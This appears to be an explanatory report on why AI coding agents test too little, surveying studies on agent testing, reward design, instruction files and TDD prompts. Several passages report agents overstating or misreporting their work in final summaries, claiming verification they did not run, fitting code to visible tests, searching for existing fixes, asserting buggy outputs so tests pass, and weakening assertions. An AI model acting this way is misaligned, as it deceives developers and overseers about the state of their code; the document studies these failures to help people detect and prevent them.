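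Tens of thousands of passing checks can hide the same problem. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 software projects that take agents hours, includes a task to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in web browsers. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its own test loop, which reported 34,212 checks passed and none failed. The agent submitted its work with full confidence, but it failed the official tests. The loop's results were correct for the cases it ran, but it had silently accepted the official tests' negative cases, where the interpreter has to reject something invalid. Sorting the checks by requirement, rather than just counting them, would probably have exposed the gap.

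Desai and colleagues name poor self-verification as the main cause of 21 of the 526 failed runs they classified, or 4.0%. The language model that read the logs also flagged some weakness in the agent's own testing in 524 of the 526. The larger number means little, because almost any failed run lacked the test that would have caught the failure.

### Comparing the final report with the log

Many developers read only the agent's final report, so a false statement about testing can do more harm than a missing test. Measured rates of these false statements vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things.

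In one test from the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026), a model has to summarize a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarizes the card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement, but the test was designed to measure honesty and the failures were easy to see.

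A subtler fault is reporting code as verified without running a relevant check after the last edit, as in the `average` log. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found this in 22 of 510 runs (4.3%) under one setup and 32 of 510 (6.3%) under another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates are approximate because a single AI assistant reviewed the logs, and it had access to the overall results.

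In *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development examples, but it had never run the version it delivered. Across the study's building and optimization tasks, nine final reports conflicted with the logs, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs, so claims of success deserve most of a reviewer's attention.

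Researchers find errors much more often when they check every claim in reports from ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the logs behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162, or 37.2%. The researchers used a fairly strict standard and didn't label a claim unfaithful merely because no test had checked it. The reports came from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, and most of the responses in that dataset come from Claude models, so the rate may differ for other developers and models.

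Few of these errors seem to be invented test results. Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Only 21 of them (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, while 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a misquoted test, so the true share of misreported checks could be higher. In many cases, though, the agent had run a real test and claimed too much from it:

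- An agent ran a plugin's startup test with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt.
- Another agent filtered the output of a code checker so that only the summary line remained, then reported "All clean." The summary showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors. A later check found one.
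- A third reported that a fix was live and healthy. The health check was genuine, but it described the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. That share grew over time, even though the overall rate of episodes fell. The study could count only the errors that developers noticed and mentioned, so these figures don't measure how often agents' reports are wrong.

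A language model can do much of the work of comparing a report with its log, especially when given specific instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both documents and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of those the researchers had identified, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. They then had the same model extract each claim, look for its evidence and check for the kinds of error they had seen before. This caught 87.0%, with 90.9% of the alarms correct. Some false alarms were overcautious, such as one the model raised because nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that a successful installation command normally creates. The method still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so when a decision to merge or deploy depends on a claim, a person should find the supporting command in the log and check which version of the code it ran on.

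## Finding out why an agent tested too little

A log of an agent's actions seldom shows why it took them. Suppose an agent fixes `average` and submits the patch without a test. The model might be bad at writing tests, or its training might never have rewarded writing them. The prompt may have included an instruction to leave test files alone, the project's tests may not run on the agent's machine, or the agent may have been close to a step limit. These causes need different remedies. For example, asking more firmly for tests won't help if the test command crashes.

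The best way to tell the causes apart is to rerun the task with one thing changed. If the agent writes a good test when asked, it already had the ability. If it starts testing after someone repairs the test setup or raises the limit, then the setup or the limit was the obstacle. Each version needs several runs, because the same agent can test in one run and not in the next.

### Whether agents can write good tests when asked

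In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, Pasternak and colleagues deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust, and had three agents write new ones. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The researchers also renamed parts of the code and removed most of its documentation, so that the models couldn't easily reproduce tests they had memorized.

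Conditions were close to ideal. Every project already built, the prompt gave the command for running the tests, and the agents had no token limit. The prompt asked for tests that a maintainer would accept, covering error paths and edge cases, with assertions that would fail if the behaviour changed. The researchers then planted up to 120 small faults in each project, such as a flipped comparison, and measured the share that each set of tests caught:

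| Faults caught | All 240 projects | Small (90) | Medium (90) | Large (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 86.3% | 81.7% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 77.6% | 85.2% | 78.6% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 72.4% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 54.6% |
| Human authors | 62.5% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 56.6% |

All three agents beat the human authors overall, but their lead shrank in larger projects. Codex did no better than the human authors in projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines. This may have more to do with effort than ability. Codex spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each large project and wrote 58 tests, while Claude Code spent 38 minutes and wrote 503. Nothing in the set-up forced Codex to stop so early. The study tested each model only in its own scaffold, so it can't show whether the model or the scaffold caused Codex to stop early.

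Experienced testers are less impressed with agents' tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Dan Luu reports asking people who care about testing what they think of the tests that models write. All of them said that models write poor tests by default, and still do when asked for more. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, finds models especially bad at adversarial testing, where a person keeps trying odd inputs and combinations until something breaks.

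These views are compatible with the study. Almost any test that runs a line and checks the result will catch a flipped comparison, but a compiler bug may appear only when a program combines several unusual features. The human tests also missed more than a third of the planted faults, so beating them is a modest achievement. And the agents were testing finished code, which is easier than testing their own fixes, because then they have to write a test that exposes a mistake they haven't noticed.

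Given the study's results, lack of ability is an unlikely reason for a current agent to leave a two-line fix untested, though it could still explain weak tests of difficult code. The study is weaker evidence about the AIDev pull requests, because older models from 2025 wrote them.

Pasternak and colleagues also examined 675 logs of Codex writing tests, three for each of 225 projects. In 55.7% of the runs, the agent never tried to measure coverage, so it had test results but no measurement of what the tests missed. In 15.3%, it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped behaviour it should have tested. In 11.1%, it kept an assertion that was trivial or that treated buggy behaviour as correct.

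The instructions partly explain one of these bugs. The agent noticed that a geometry library calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr², and then wrote a test requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, when the correct area is 4π. The prompt prohibited changes to the library and told the agent to finish with every test passing, so it couldn't keep a test of the correct formula. It could still have reported the bug and left the area untested.

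To address these failures, the researchers then prompted Codex to list all the source files first, work out expected results independently of the program's output, and use a coverage report to find gaps. Across 41 projects, the share of faults caught rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, and line coverage from 92.2% to 96.4%. They ran the new prompt only once per project, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the results suggest that some of the weakness was due to habit.

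### What a reward for passing hidden tests teaches

If agents can test when asked, their training may explain why they often don't test unasked. When the only reward in reinforcement learning is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't, a good test written by the agent gets no direct credit. The agent's own tests don't count in benchmark grading either.

Testing can still earn credit indirectly if it leads to better patches. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a bug and runs a test of its own in four of them:

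| Invented example | Attempts | Correct patches | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran its own test | 4 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Ran no test | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |

The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Because the attempts with tests succeeded more often, training makes testing more likely. In general, the difference between the two average advantages is:

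(success rate with tests − success rate without tests) / standard deviation

Here that is (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1. If both groups had succeeded equally often, the difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing about whether to test.

So this reward teaches a model to run tests that help it pass the hidden ones, which may include a throwaway script that reproduces the bug. The reward doesn't increase if the model also writes a permanent test that would protect the project next year, or checks a case that the hidden tests don't cover. This could explain why an agent might test a lot during a run and still deliver no tests.

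A penalty for long runs can turn the incentive against testing. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the training of a coding model by Cursor, the company behind the agent of that name. Its reward includes this penalty:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the penalty is 2 at *x* = 3, 4 at *x* = 8 and 6 at *x* = 15, so the first three units of effort add as much penalty as the next five, or the seven after that. An extra test run therefore adds the most penalty on short, easy tasks, where it is also least likely to change the result.

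The effect is clearest when all eight attempts succeed. Suppose the four that ran a test score 0.98 after the penalty and the other four score 1.00. The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempts that ran a test an advantage of −1 and the others +1. This gap is as large as the one between correct and incorrect patches in the first example. Cursor leaves out the division because it magnifies small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct. Without it, the advantages are only −0.01 and +0.01, but they still favour skipping the test.

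### What developers have published about training

Cursor and OpenAI have both said they want their models to test their code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists writing tests among the things a strong software agent must do. The model's reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. The reward for good engineering practice might give some credit for tests, but the additional rewards Cursor describes concern coding style, communication and tool use.

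There is some evidence that models learn testing indirectly. Cursor's *Composer*, the announcement of the first model in the series, reports that the model learned to write and run unit tests "on its own" during reinforcement learning. Training should have this effect if tests improve patches, but Cursor gives no figures for how often the model tested before and after training.

According to *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train codex-1 to run tests repeatedly until they passed and to write code that matched people's style and preferences in pull requests. *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes the training of GPT-5-Codex in almost the same words. Neither document explains how the reward worked. An agent can learn to run tests until they pass without learning to write tests that would reveal its mistakes. Learning to match human pull requests may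 not help much either, since Milanese and colleagues found tests in only 40% of them.

Long runs make it harder to teach any single habit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the run's reward. The same is probably true of one skipped test. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to match those changed probabilities without the hint. It has used this method for coding style and communication, among other things, and the method could presumably target skipped tests too.

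Small gaps in a reward can change what an agent does. Cursor found that Composer had learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward never penalized it for code it hadn't written. The model made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward. This makes it more plausible that incentives also explain why agents test too little, though it doesn't show that they do.

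Developers can also reward tests directly, as *CURE*, a 2025 training method, does by scoring a model's unit tests along with its code.

### How agents get the reward without testing

Hidden tests are an imperfect measure of whether a patch is right. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that tests capture only a small part of what a user wants. When tests give the wrong verdict, training reinforces incorrect patches or discourages correct ones. The paper reports training tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the request, or required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. On such a task, an agent that carefully tests the stated requirement can score worse than one that doesn't.

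The reward also depends only on the final state of the code, so an agent can earn it by finding an existing solution. In logs from one Qwen model, the agent did this in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Other shortcuts were more common but didn't seem to help. In 30.0% of attempts, for example, the agent fitted its code to tests it could see, and only 51.6% of those attempts passed. These are correlations, and the agent may have taken different shortcuts on tasks of different difficulty.

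The Qwen team then trained the model with and without a monitor that penalized suspicious behaviour, and compared the results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Average over three benchmarks | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts flagged for a shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed, but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The raw score in the bottom row, the sum of the two rows above it, is misleading because it is higher for the model trained without the monitor. The improvement in unflagged passes may be somewhat overstated, because the monitor determines what counts as a shortcut and the model learned not to trigger it. The team reduced this risk by regularly reviewing new logs and adding any new tricks to the monitor's list.

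Shortcuts weaken the indirect incentive to test. Being able to look up the fix raises an agent's success rate without tests, so the agent gains little from reproducing the bug. In the example of eight attempts, if all four untested attempts had found the fix online, they would have succeeded more often than the tested ones, and training would have discouraged testing.

The mechanism behind the incentive explanation is therefore well supported, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much it matters in a particular product. It would help to measure how often a model tests its code at several points during training, using the same prompt and tasks each time. A drop in testing on tasks the model already solves would suggest a length penalty.

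### Broken test setups and tight limits

Sometimes the cause is the agent's environment rather than the model. A project's tests may need a database, a particular compiler or a package that the agent's machine lacks. The same problem forced Dipongkor and colleagues to leave many Python projects out of their coverage figures. The original version of Codex had no internet access during a task, so it couldn't download anything that the developer's setup script had left out.

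The logs that Pasternak and colleagues examined suggest that missing tools matter even in a well-prepared project. Codex tried to measure coverage in 211 runs, but only 99 runs recorded a successful measurement. The agents were offline, so they couldn't install a missing coverage tool.

You can easily confirm a broken setup by running the project's test command by hand in the agent's environment, on the code as it was before the agent started. If the command fails, the setup needs repair before anyone draws conclusions about the model. It also helps to put the command in `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that Codex reads, as OpenAI recommends. OpenAI's published system message requires the agent to run every check listed there after its last edit, even for a simple change. That rule covers existing checks, so it won't lead the agent to write a new test unless the file includes an instruction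 to write one.

When a limit on steps, tokens or time is the cause, the agent tests early in the run and stops as the limit approaches, or the run ends in the middle of an edit. Test-driven development is especially likely to hit a limit because it takes many small steps. In a small experiment in Birgitta Böckeler's *TDD inside the agent loop*, runs with test-driven development used about three to eight times as many tokens as runs without it, although many of those tokens were cheap rereadings of earlier text. If raising the limit doesn't produce more testing, the limit wasn't the cause. Codex's short runs on large projects show that an agent can stop early even without a token limit.

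### Conjectures about missing training examples

Two other explanations are plausible but have little direct evidence. Ivett Ördög, whom Böckeler quotes, suggests that models learned from finished functions and descriptions of them, and saw very few step-by-step examples of test-driven development. A project's files usually contain the final code and tests but don't show which the programmer wrote first. This would explain why an agent can produce a good set of tests for finished code but often writes the code first when told to start with a failing test. It doesn't explain a complete absence of tests, since public projects contain plenty of them. Nobody has measured how common step-by-step examples are in the training data of the main models. Researchers could test the idea by fine-tuning a model on many of these examples and checking whether it then follows test-driven development more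 reliably.

Luu offers a different conjecture, based on what others have said, that models become good at work for which someone has built a training environment, a set of tasks with automatic scoring, and that perhaps too few people have built good ones for testing. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI did train GPT-5-Codex on engineering work that included adding tests, but the scoring may still be the problem. If an environment rewards tests merely for passing, `assert True` gets full marks. A better one would also require the tests to fail on faulty code. Luu's suggestion remains a guess without details of how the companies score such tasks.

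### Matching symptoms to causes

It makes sense to check the instructions, the test command and the limits before blaming the model, because they are the easiest to check. The likely causes below are starting points, and a rerun with the suggested change will show whether the diagnosis was right.

| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a project file tells the agent to leave tests alone | Instructions | Say that new tests belong in the patch |
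| The test command crashes or finds no tests, and the agent moves on | Broken test setup | Repair the setup and write down the exact command |
| Testing stops near a step or token limit | Tight limit | Raise the limit or split the task |
| The setup works and there is room to spare, but the agent runs no test | Habit, possibly from training | Ask for a test of one named behaviour |
| The agent tests with scripts, then deletes them | Reward or instructions that value only the patch | Ask it to turn the useful scripts into permanent tests |
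| New tests pass but never run the new code | No coverage feedback | Have the agent check coverage of its added lines |
| Expected values match the program's earlier output | Tests copied from the code | Supply expected results from the requirements |
| The agent searches for the original fix | Shortcut | Remove later project history and restrict web access |
| Tests written on request still miss simple planted faults | Lack of ability | Try a stronger model or have a person write the key tests |

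## Asking for more tests in the prompt

The easiest way to get an agent to test more is to ask for tests, either in the prompt for one task or in the project's instruction file. Agents mostly comply. But in the largest experiment on the question, models that were asked to write test files resolved no more issues than they did without the request.

### What an instruction leaves open

Here are three ways to ask for tests of the fix to `average`:

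| Instruction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| "Always run the tests before you finish." | The agent writes no new test, runs only one file of existing tests, or weakens an assertion that fails |
| "Write at least one new test for your change." | The agent misreads the request and writes `assert average([]) == 0` |
| "`average([])` should return `None`. Add a test for this to `tests/test_stats.py` and check that it fails on the original code. Run that file after your last edit and show me the output." | The code still crashes on an empty tuple, or the fix breaks a report elsewhere in the project |

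The longest request is the safest because the user supplies the expected value, so the agent has no reason to copy it from the program's output. The request still covers only the case the user thought of. *Best Practices for Claude Code* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, also recommends supplying expected values. Its example adds sample inputs and the correct result for each to a bare request for a function that validates email addresses.

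### Advice from Willison, Anthropic and OpenAI

In *First run the tests* (February 2026), the programmer Simon Willison recommends starting each session on an existing project with roughly those four words. The agent then has to find out how to run the tests, which makes it likely to run them again later. The number of tests also gives it a rough idea of the project's size, and running them makes it more likely to add its own. Willison offers no measurements, but the advice takes little time to follow unless the tests are slow.

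Running the tests first also records which tests failed before the agent changed anything, a benefit Willison doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues found that agents often dismissed a failing test as unrelated to their changes without checking the starting code. With a test run at the start of the log, anyone can check whether that test was already failing.

Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code say that Claude stops when the work looks done. Without a check to run, it can judge only by appearance, and the user has to find every mistake. Anthropic therefore suggests naming a check in the prompt, such as a set of tests, and telling Claude to keep working until the check passes. It also suggests asking Claude to show evidence, such as the command it ran and the output, instead of just saying that the work succeeded.

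That second suggestion guards against an uncommon fault. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the 14 agents and models never did.

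OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex recommends ending a prompt with a "done when" condition, such as a bug no longer reproducing. It also advises users to ask the agent to write tests "when needed" and run the relevant checks. "When needed" is a weak instruction for an agent that tests too little, because it lets the agent decide. The instruction file for OpenAI's own Agents SDK projects is stricter, requiring a verification step whenever runtime code, tests, examples or build behaviour change.

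A rule can also specify which tests to run. *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse* (Vaughan, 2026) cites the instruction file in Codex's source code, which tells agents to run the tests for the part they changed, and to run the full set only after changing shared code. This saves time, and the exception for shared code reduces the risk of missing a failure elsewhere.

Vaughan also warns that the quickest way for an agent to make a failing test pass is to weaken the test's assertion. A rule against editing existing tests would prevent this, but it would also block legitimate updates, which Milanese and colleagues found agents already make less often than people do. A better rule might allow edits but require the agent to list and justify each one in its final report.

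The same request for tests can have different effects in different products, because each scaffold has its own instructions. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to reconstruct moving scenes, recorded some of these instructions. In the mode where Codex never asks the user for approval, its instructions already told it to "proactively run tests, lint and do whatever you need" to complete the task. The Claude Code instructions that the researchers captured emphasized honest reporting of failed tests and skipped steps, but the researchers saw no equally broad instruction to run tests. A user's request for tests may therefore add less in Codex than in Claude Code.

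### An experiment with 2,000 pairs of runs

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of asking directly by running four models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a changed prompt. They compared each run with the same model's public run on the same task under the original prompt, for a total of 2,000 pairs.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were instructed to write at least one new runnable test file, separate from the project's existing tests. For Gemini, the scaffold repeated this instruction in its feedback after each action. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, which normally write test files in most runs, were instructed not to write any new test files or scripts, and the default prompt's advice to test edge cases was removed. They could still run existing tests or type short checks on the command line.

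| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Write tests | Write tests | Write no tests | Write no tests |
| Runs with new test files | 2.4% → 95.6% | 62.0% → 97.8% | 97.6% → 30.2% | 88.4% → 14.6% |
| Issues resolved, of 500 | 359 → 359 | 371 → 366 | 317 → 304 | 300 → 291 |
| Issues gained / lost | 27 / 27 | 17 / 22 | 43 / 56 | 48 / 57 |
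| 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | −2.8 to +2.8 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −5.8 to +2.2 |
| Input tokens | +9.0% | −3.7% | −49.0% | −32.9% |
| Output tokens | +19.8% | −1.5% | −43.1% | −14.0% |

GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour the most, going from writing no test file to writing at least one on 93.2% of the tasks. It resolved 359 issues under each prompt, though not the same ones, and used 19.8% more output tokens when asked for tests. Gemini's token use changed little, perhaps because it already wrote test files in most runs, and the changes could easily be due to chance.

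When told not to write tests, Kimi used about half as many input tokens and resolved 13 fewer issues. Under the original prompt, it used about 164 million more input tokens over the 500 tasks, so if the difference in resolved issues is real, each additional fix took about 12.6 million tokens. That is roughly twelve times Kimi's average of about 1.05 million per resolved issue under that prompt. The extra tokens could still be worthwhile for fixing a serious bug.

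One likely reason extra tests didn't help GPT-5.2 is that the prompt asked only for a file that runs. A script that prints a few values meets that requirement, and so does a test that repeats the mistake in the patch, the problem Tao and colleagues warned about.

### How much the experiment can show

None of the four changes in resolved issues is statistically significant under McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose result changed. That doesn't prove the prompts had no effect. Kimi gained 43 resolved issues and lost 56. Tossing a coin 99 times would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation. So is a modest loss, because the confidence interval runs from about 32 fewer resolved issues to 6 more. For GPT-5.2, it runs from 14 fewer to 14 more.

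Both models resolved fewer issues when told not to write tests. Together they gained 91 issues and lost 113. If the results are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that writing tests helps a little.

Each model also ran only once per task under each prompt, and agents' results vary from run to run. Kimi wrote test files under both prompts on 148 tasks, and its result still changed on 24 of them (16%). On the 340 tasks where it stopped writing test files, its result changed on 73 (21%). Many of these changes therefore probably have nothing to do with tests. Identifying the issues that tests help to resolve would require several runs per task under each prompt.

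The software also differed between some of the pairs. All the new runs used release 1.17.2 of the scaffold, but the public Gemini runs used 1.15.0, and those for Kimi and DeepSeek used 1.17.1. Only the GPT-5.2 runs used the same release in both conditions. Some of the new runs also reached the models through a different service. Chen and colleagues therefore describe differences between the two conditions and don't attribute them to the prompt alone.

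For Kimi and DeepSeek, the new prompt banned scripts as well as tests, so some of the savings may have come from skipping scripts that reproduced the bug. The experiment can't separate those savings from the savings from skipping tests.

The result is fairly good evidence that telling GPT-5.2 to write a test file doesn't raise its score by more than about three percentage points. It is weaker evidence about newer models, or about requests that specify what the test should check. The score also doesn't measure the tests' later value to the project. A team that wants to keep the tests may be happy to pay for 20% more output tokens, but it should ask the agent to put them in the project's test folder. It should then check what the tests assert.

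### Instruction files

Developers who want tests on every task can ask for them in an instruction file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or, for Claude Code, `CLAUDE.md`. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample of 300 projects in which 249 gave test commands in these files, but far fewer gave guidance on test strategy, mocking or coverage.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled experiment. It tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. With an instruction file, the agents ran more tests and read more of the code. Files the agents generated themselves raised costs by 20% on the SWE-bench tasks and 23% on the new tasks, while the success rate fell by 0.5 and 2 percentage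 points. With the developers' own files, the success rate rose by 2.4 points and costs rose by up to 19%. The increases in cost were statistically significant, but the changes in success rate were not.

To find out what each part of the generated files contributed, the researchers removed one part at a time and reran GPT-5.2. These are the results for the part on how to run the project's tests:

| | Full file | Without the testing part |
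|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks resolved | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Cost per task | $0.33 | $0.28 |
| New tasks resolved | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Cost per task | $0.47 | $0.37 |

Removing the testing part cut costs by 16% on the SWE-bench tasks and 21% on the new ones. Success rose on one set of tasks and fell on the other, but neither change was significant. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, more testing likewise raised GPT-5.2's cost without a detectable change in its score.

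*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on cost. The researchers had Codex redo 124 small pull requests with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median run was 28.6% shorter and used 16.6% fewer output tokens, but median total tokens, which include everything the model reads, rose by 1.3%. The tasks were limited to changes of at most 100 lines, and the researchers didn't measure whether the code was correct. An instruction file may well save time on small changes by telling the agent where things are, but this study can't show whether the agent skipped useful checks.

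A context file can also usefully reduce testing. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, evaluated 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text as needed. Runs also became about 24% shorter. This pattern comes from a post hoc analysis of a handful of tasks, so it needs confirmation. Across all the projects, context files made almost no difference to success. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without them and 25 of 45 with them, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without them and 29 of 51 with them.

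Researchers disagree about how reliably agents follow these files. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that agents follow them well, because the agents used tools such as pytest almost only when the file named them. Voria and colleagues wrote scripts to check 2,053 instructions against agents' commits in real projects. On average, agents followed an instruction about testing in 49.2% of the commits where it applied, compared with 59.8% for instructions of all kinds. Agents followed most instructions either every time (54.4% of instructions) or never (37.3%).

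The two studies measured different things. Naming a command gives the agent something easy to copy, whereas many of the instructions that Voria and colleagues checked were about how to write the code or tests. Their figures are also rough, because about three in ten of the scripts they checked by hand were wrong, and half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer. They also couldn't check instructions to run tests, because commits don't record test runs.

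Anthropic advises keeping the file short because Claude ignores rules in a bloated one. But McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), an experiment with 1,650 sessions, found no significant effect of the file's length or order on how well agents followed instructions, according to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026). *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that agents in the same experiment followed instructions less well as a session went on. In a long session, repeating the request for tests near the end may therefore help more than shortening the file.

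A team can easily check whether its own instruction changes what the agent does. A shift as large as GPT-5.2's, which went from writing test files in 2.4% of runs to 95.6%, would be obvious within ten runs. Measuring the effect on the agent's success rate is much harder. Khatri estimates that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with 80% reliability would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

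## Asking for tests first or for a named technique

When developers only ask for more tests, the agent decides how to test, so some specify a method. They may ask for test-driven development (TDD), in which the agent writes a test before each small piece of code, or name a technique such as fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs. In most trials so far, telling an agent to use TDD has raised costs or left the code slightly worse. Naming a technique barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but results with newer models are more promising.

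### The case for red/green TDD

In *Red/green TDD*, Willison recommends adding "Use red/green TDD" to prompts. Red means the new test fails, and green means it passes once the code is in place. The whole example prompt in Willison's *Changes to Red/green TDD* (2026) is a request for a Python function to extract headers from a Markdown string, followed by "Use red/green TDD". Willison argues that writing tests first guards against agents writing code that doesn't work or that nobody needs, and leaves the project with a useful set of tests. Willison also quotes Anthropic's Catherine Wu, who said in February 2025 that Claude was very good at TDD and that Anthropic's staff therefore often asked it to write tests first.

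The red step matters because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. An agent that ran `test_three_numbers` before fixing `average` would see it pass and know to write another test. An agent that writes the test first also has no output yet to copy as the expected value.

But a test that fails first can still be wrong. A test that repeats the agent's misreading of the task, such as `assert average([]) == 0`, also fails before the code is written and passes afterward. Every test of a new function fails at first because the function doesn't exist yet. Böckeler adds in *TDD inside the agent loop* that when the same agent writes the test and confirms the failure, nobody has checked that the test failed for the right reason. The agent may also skip checking that the test fails. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes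 having tests first from observing them fail.

### Thirty ways to ask for tests

Luu ran the largest trial of such instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, had to implement the Zstd compression format in Rust from its public specification, a task Luu had designed for an earlier comparison of programming languages. The agent had no internet access, and the hidden tests checked behaviour that is easy to derive from the specification.

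Luu tested 26 versions of the prompt. One included no advice on testing, and the others named a technique, a library or a tool, or gave a general instruction such as "Make no mistakes". Four further conditions supplied a skill, a file of instructions that the agent can open when it seems relevant. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at very high effort, for a total of about 4,800 runs. On average, about 63% of the runs at medium effort and 77% of those at very high effort passed every hidden test.

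Agents with no testing advice did well above average. The logs suggest why, because agents given a technique mostly wrote their usual tests and added a token use of the technique:

| Instruction | What agents did in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Use TDD | Wrote twice as many tests as usual, and had a failing test before most of the code in 67 runs |
| Use QuickCheck, a library that tests general rules on random inputs | Always used it, but checked only one rule in 63 runs |
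| Use fuzzing | Mostly sent random bytes that the program rejected at once. Ten runs built structured inputs, and about half of those found real bugs |
| Use differential testing, which compares two implementations | Did something like it in 135 runs, but never wrote two full implementations |
| Audit the code afterwards | Did so in 152 runs, and reported a problem and changed the code in 151 |

The audits gave the best results of any condition at very high effort but below-average results at medium effort, and they raised costs substantially.

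The exact ranking means little. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly above no instruction, although the agents behaved no differently, and Luu attributes the difference to chance. If all 30 conditions had the same 63% success rate, the best and worst would still typically differ by about 22 percentage points after 80 runs of each. The agents' behavior is therefore better evidence than the ranking.

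Luu had predicted, with 55% confidence, that TDD would do worse than average, and it did. The instruction changed how agents worked. Of the 160 agents told to use TDD, 67 had a failing test before writing most of the code, while none of the agents without testing advice did. But only a few followed the fine-grained cycle that Beck describes, so the trial mainly tested what agents do when asked to use TDD.

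### Tests that could not reveal the bug

TDD agents wrote more tests of every kind, but many of the tests were too easy. One hard part of Zstd is handling data split into four streams, where the decoder uses a small "jump table" of stream lengths to find where each stream begins. TDD agents wrote more tests of this feature than agents with no advice, yet they failed the hidden test for it more often. In many of their tests, all four streams were identical, so a program that mixed them up would still give the right answer.

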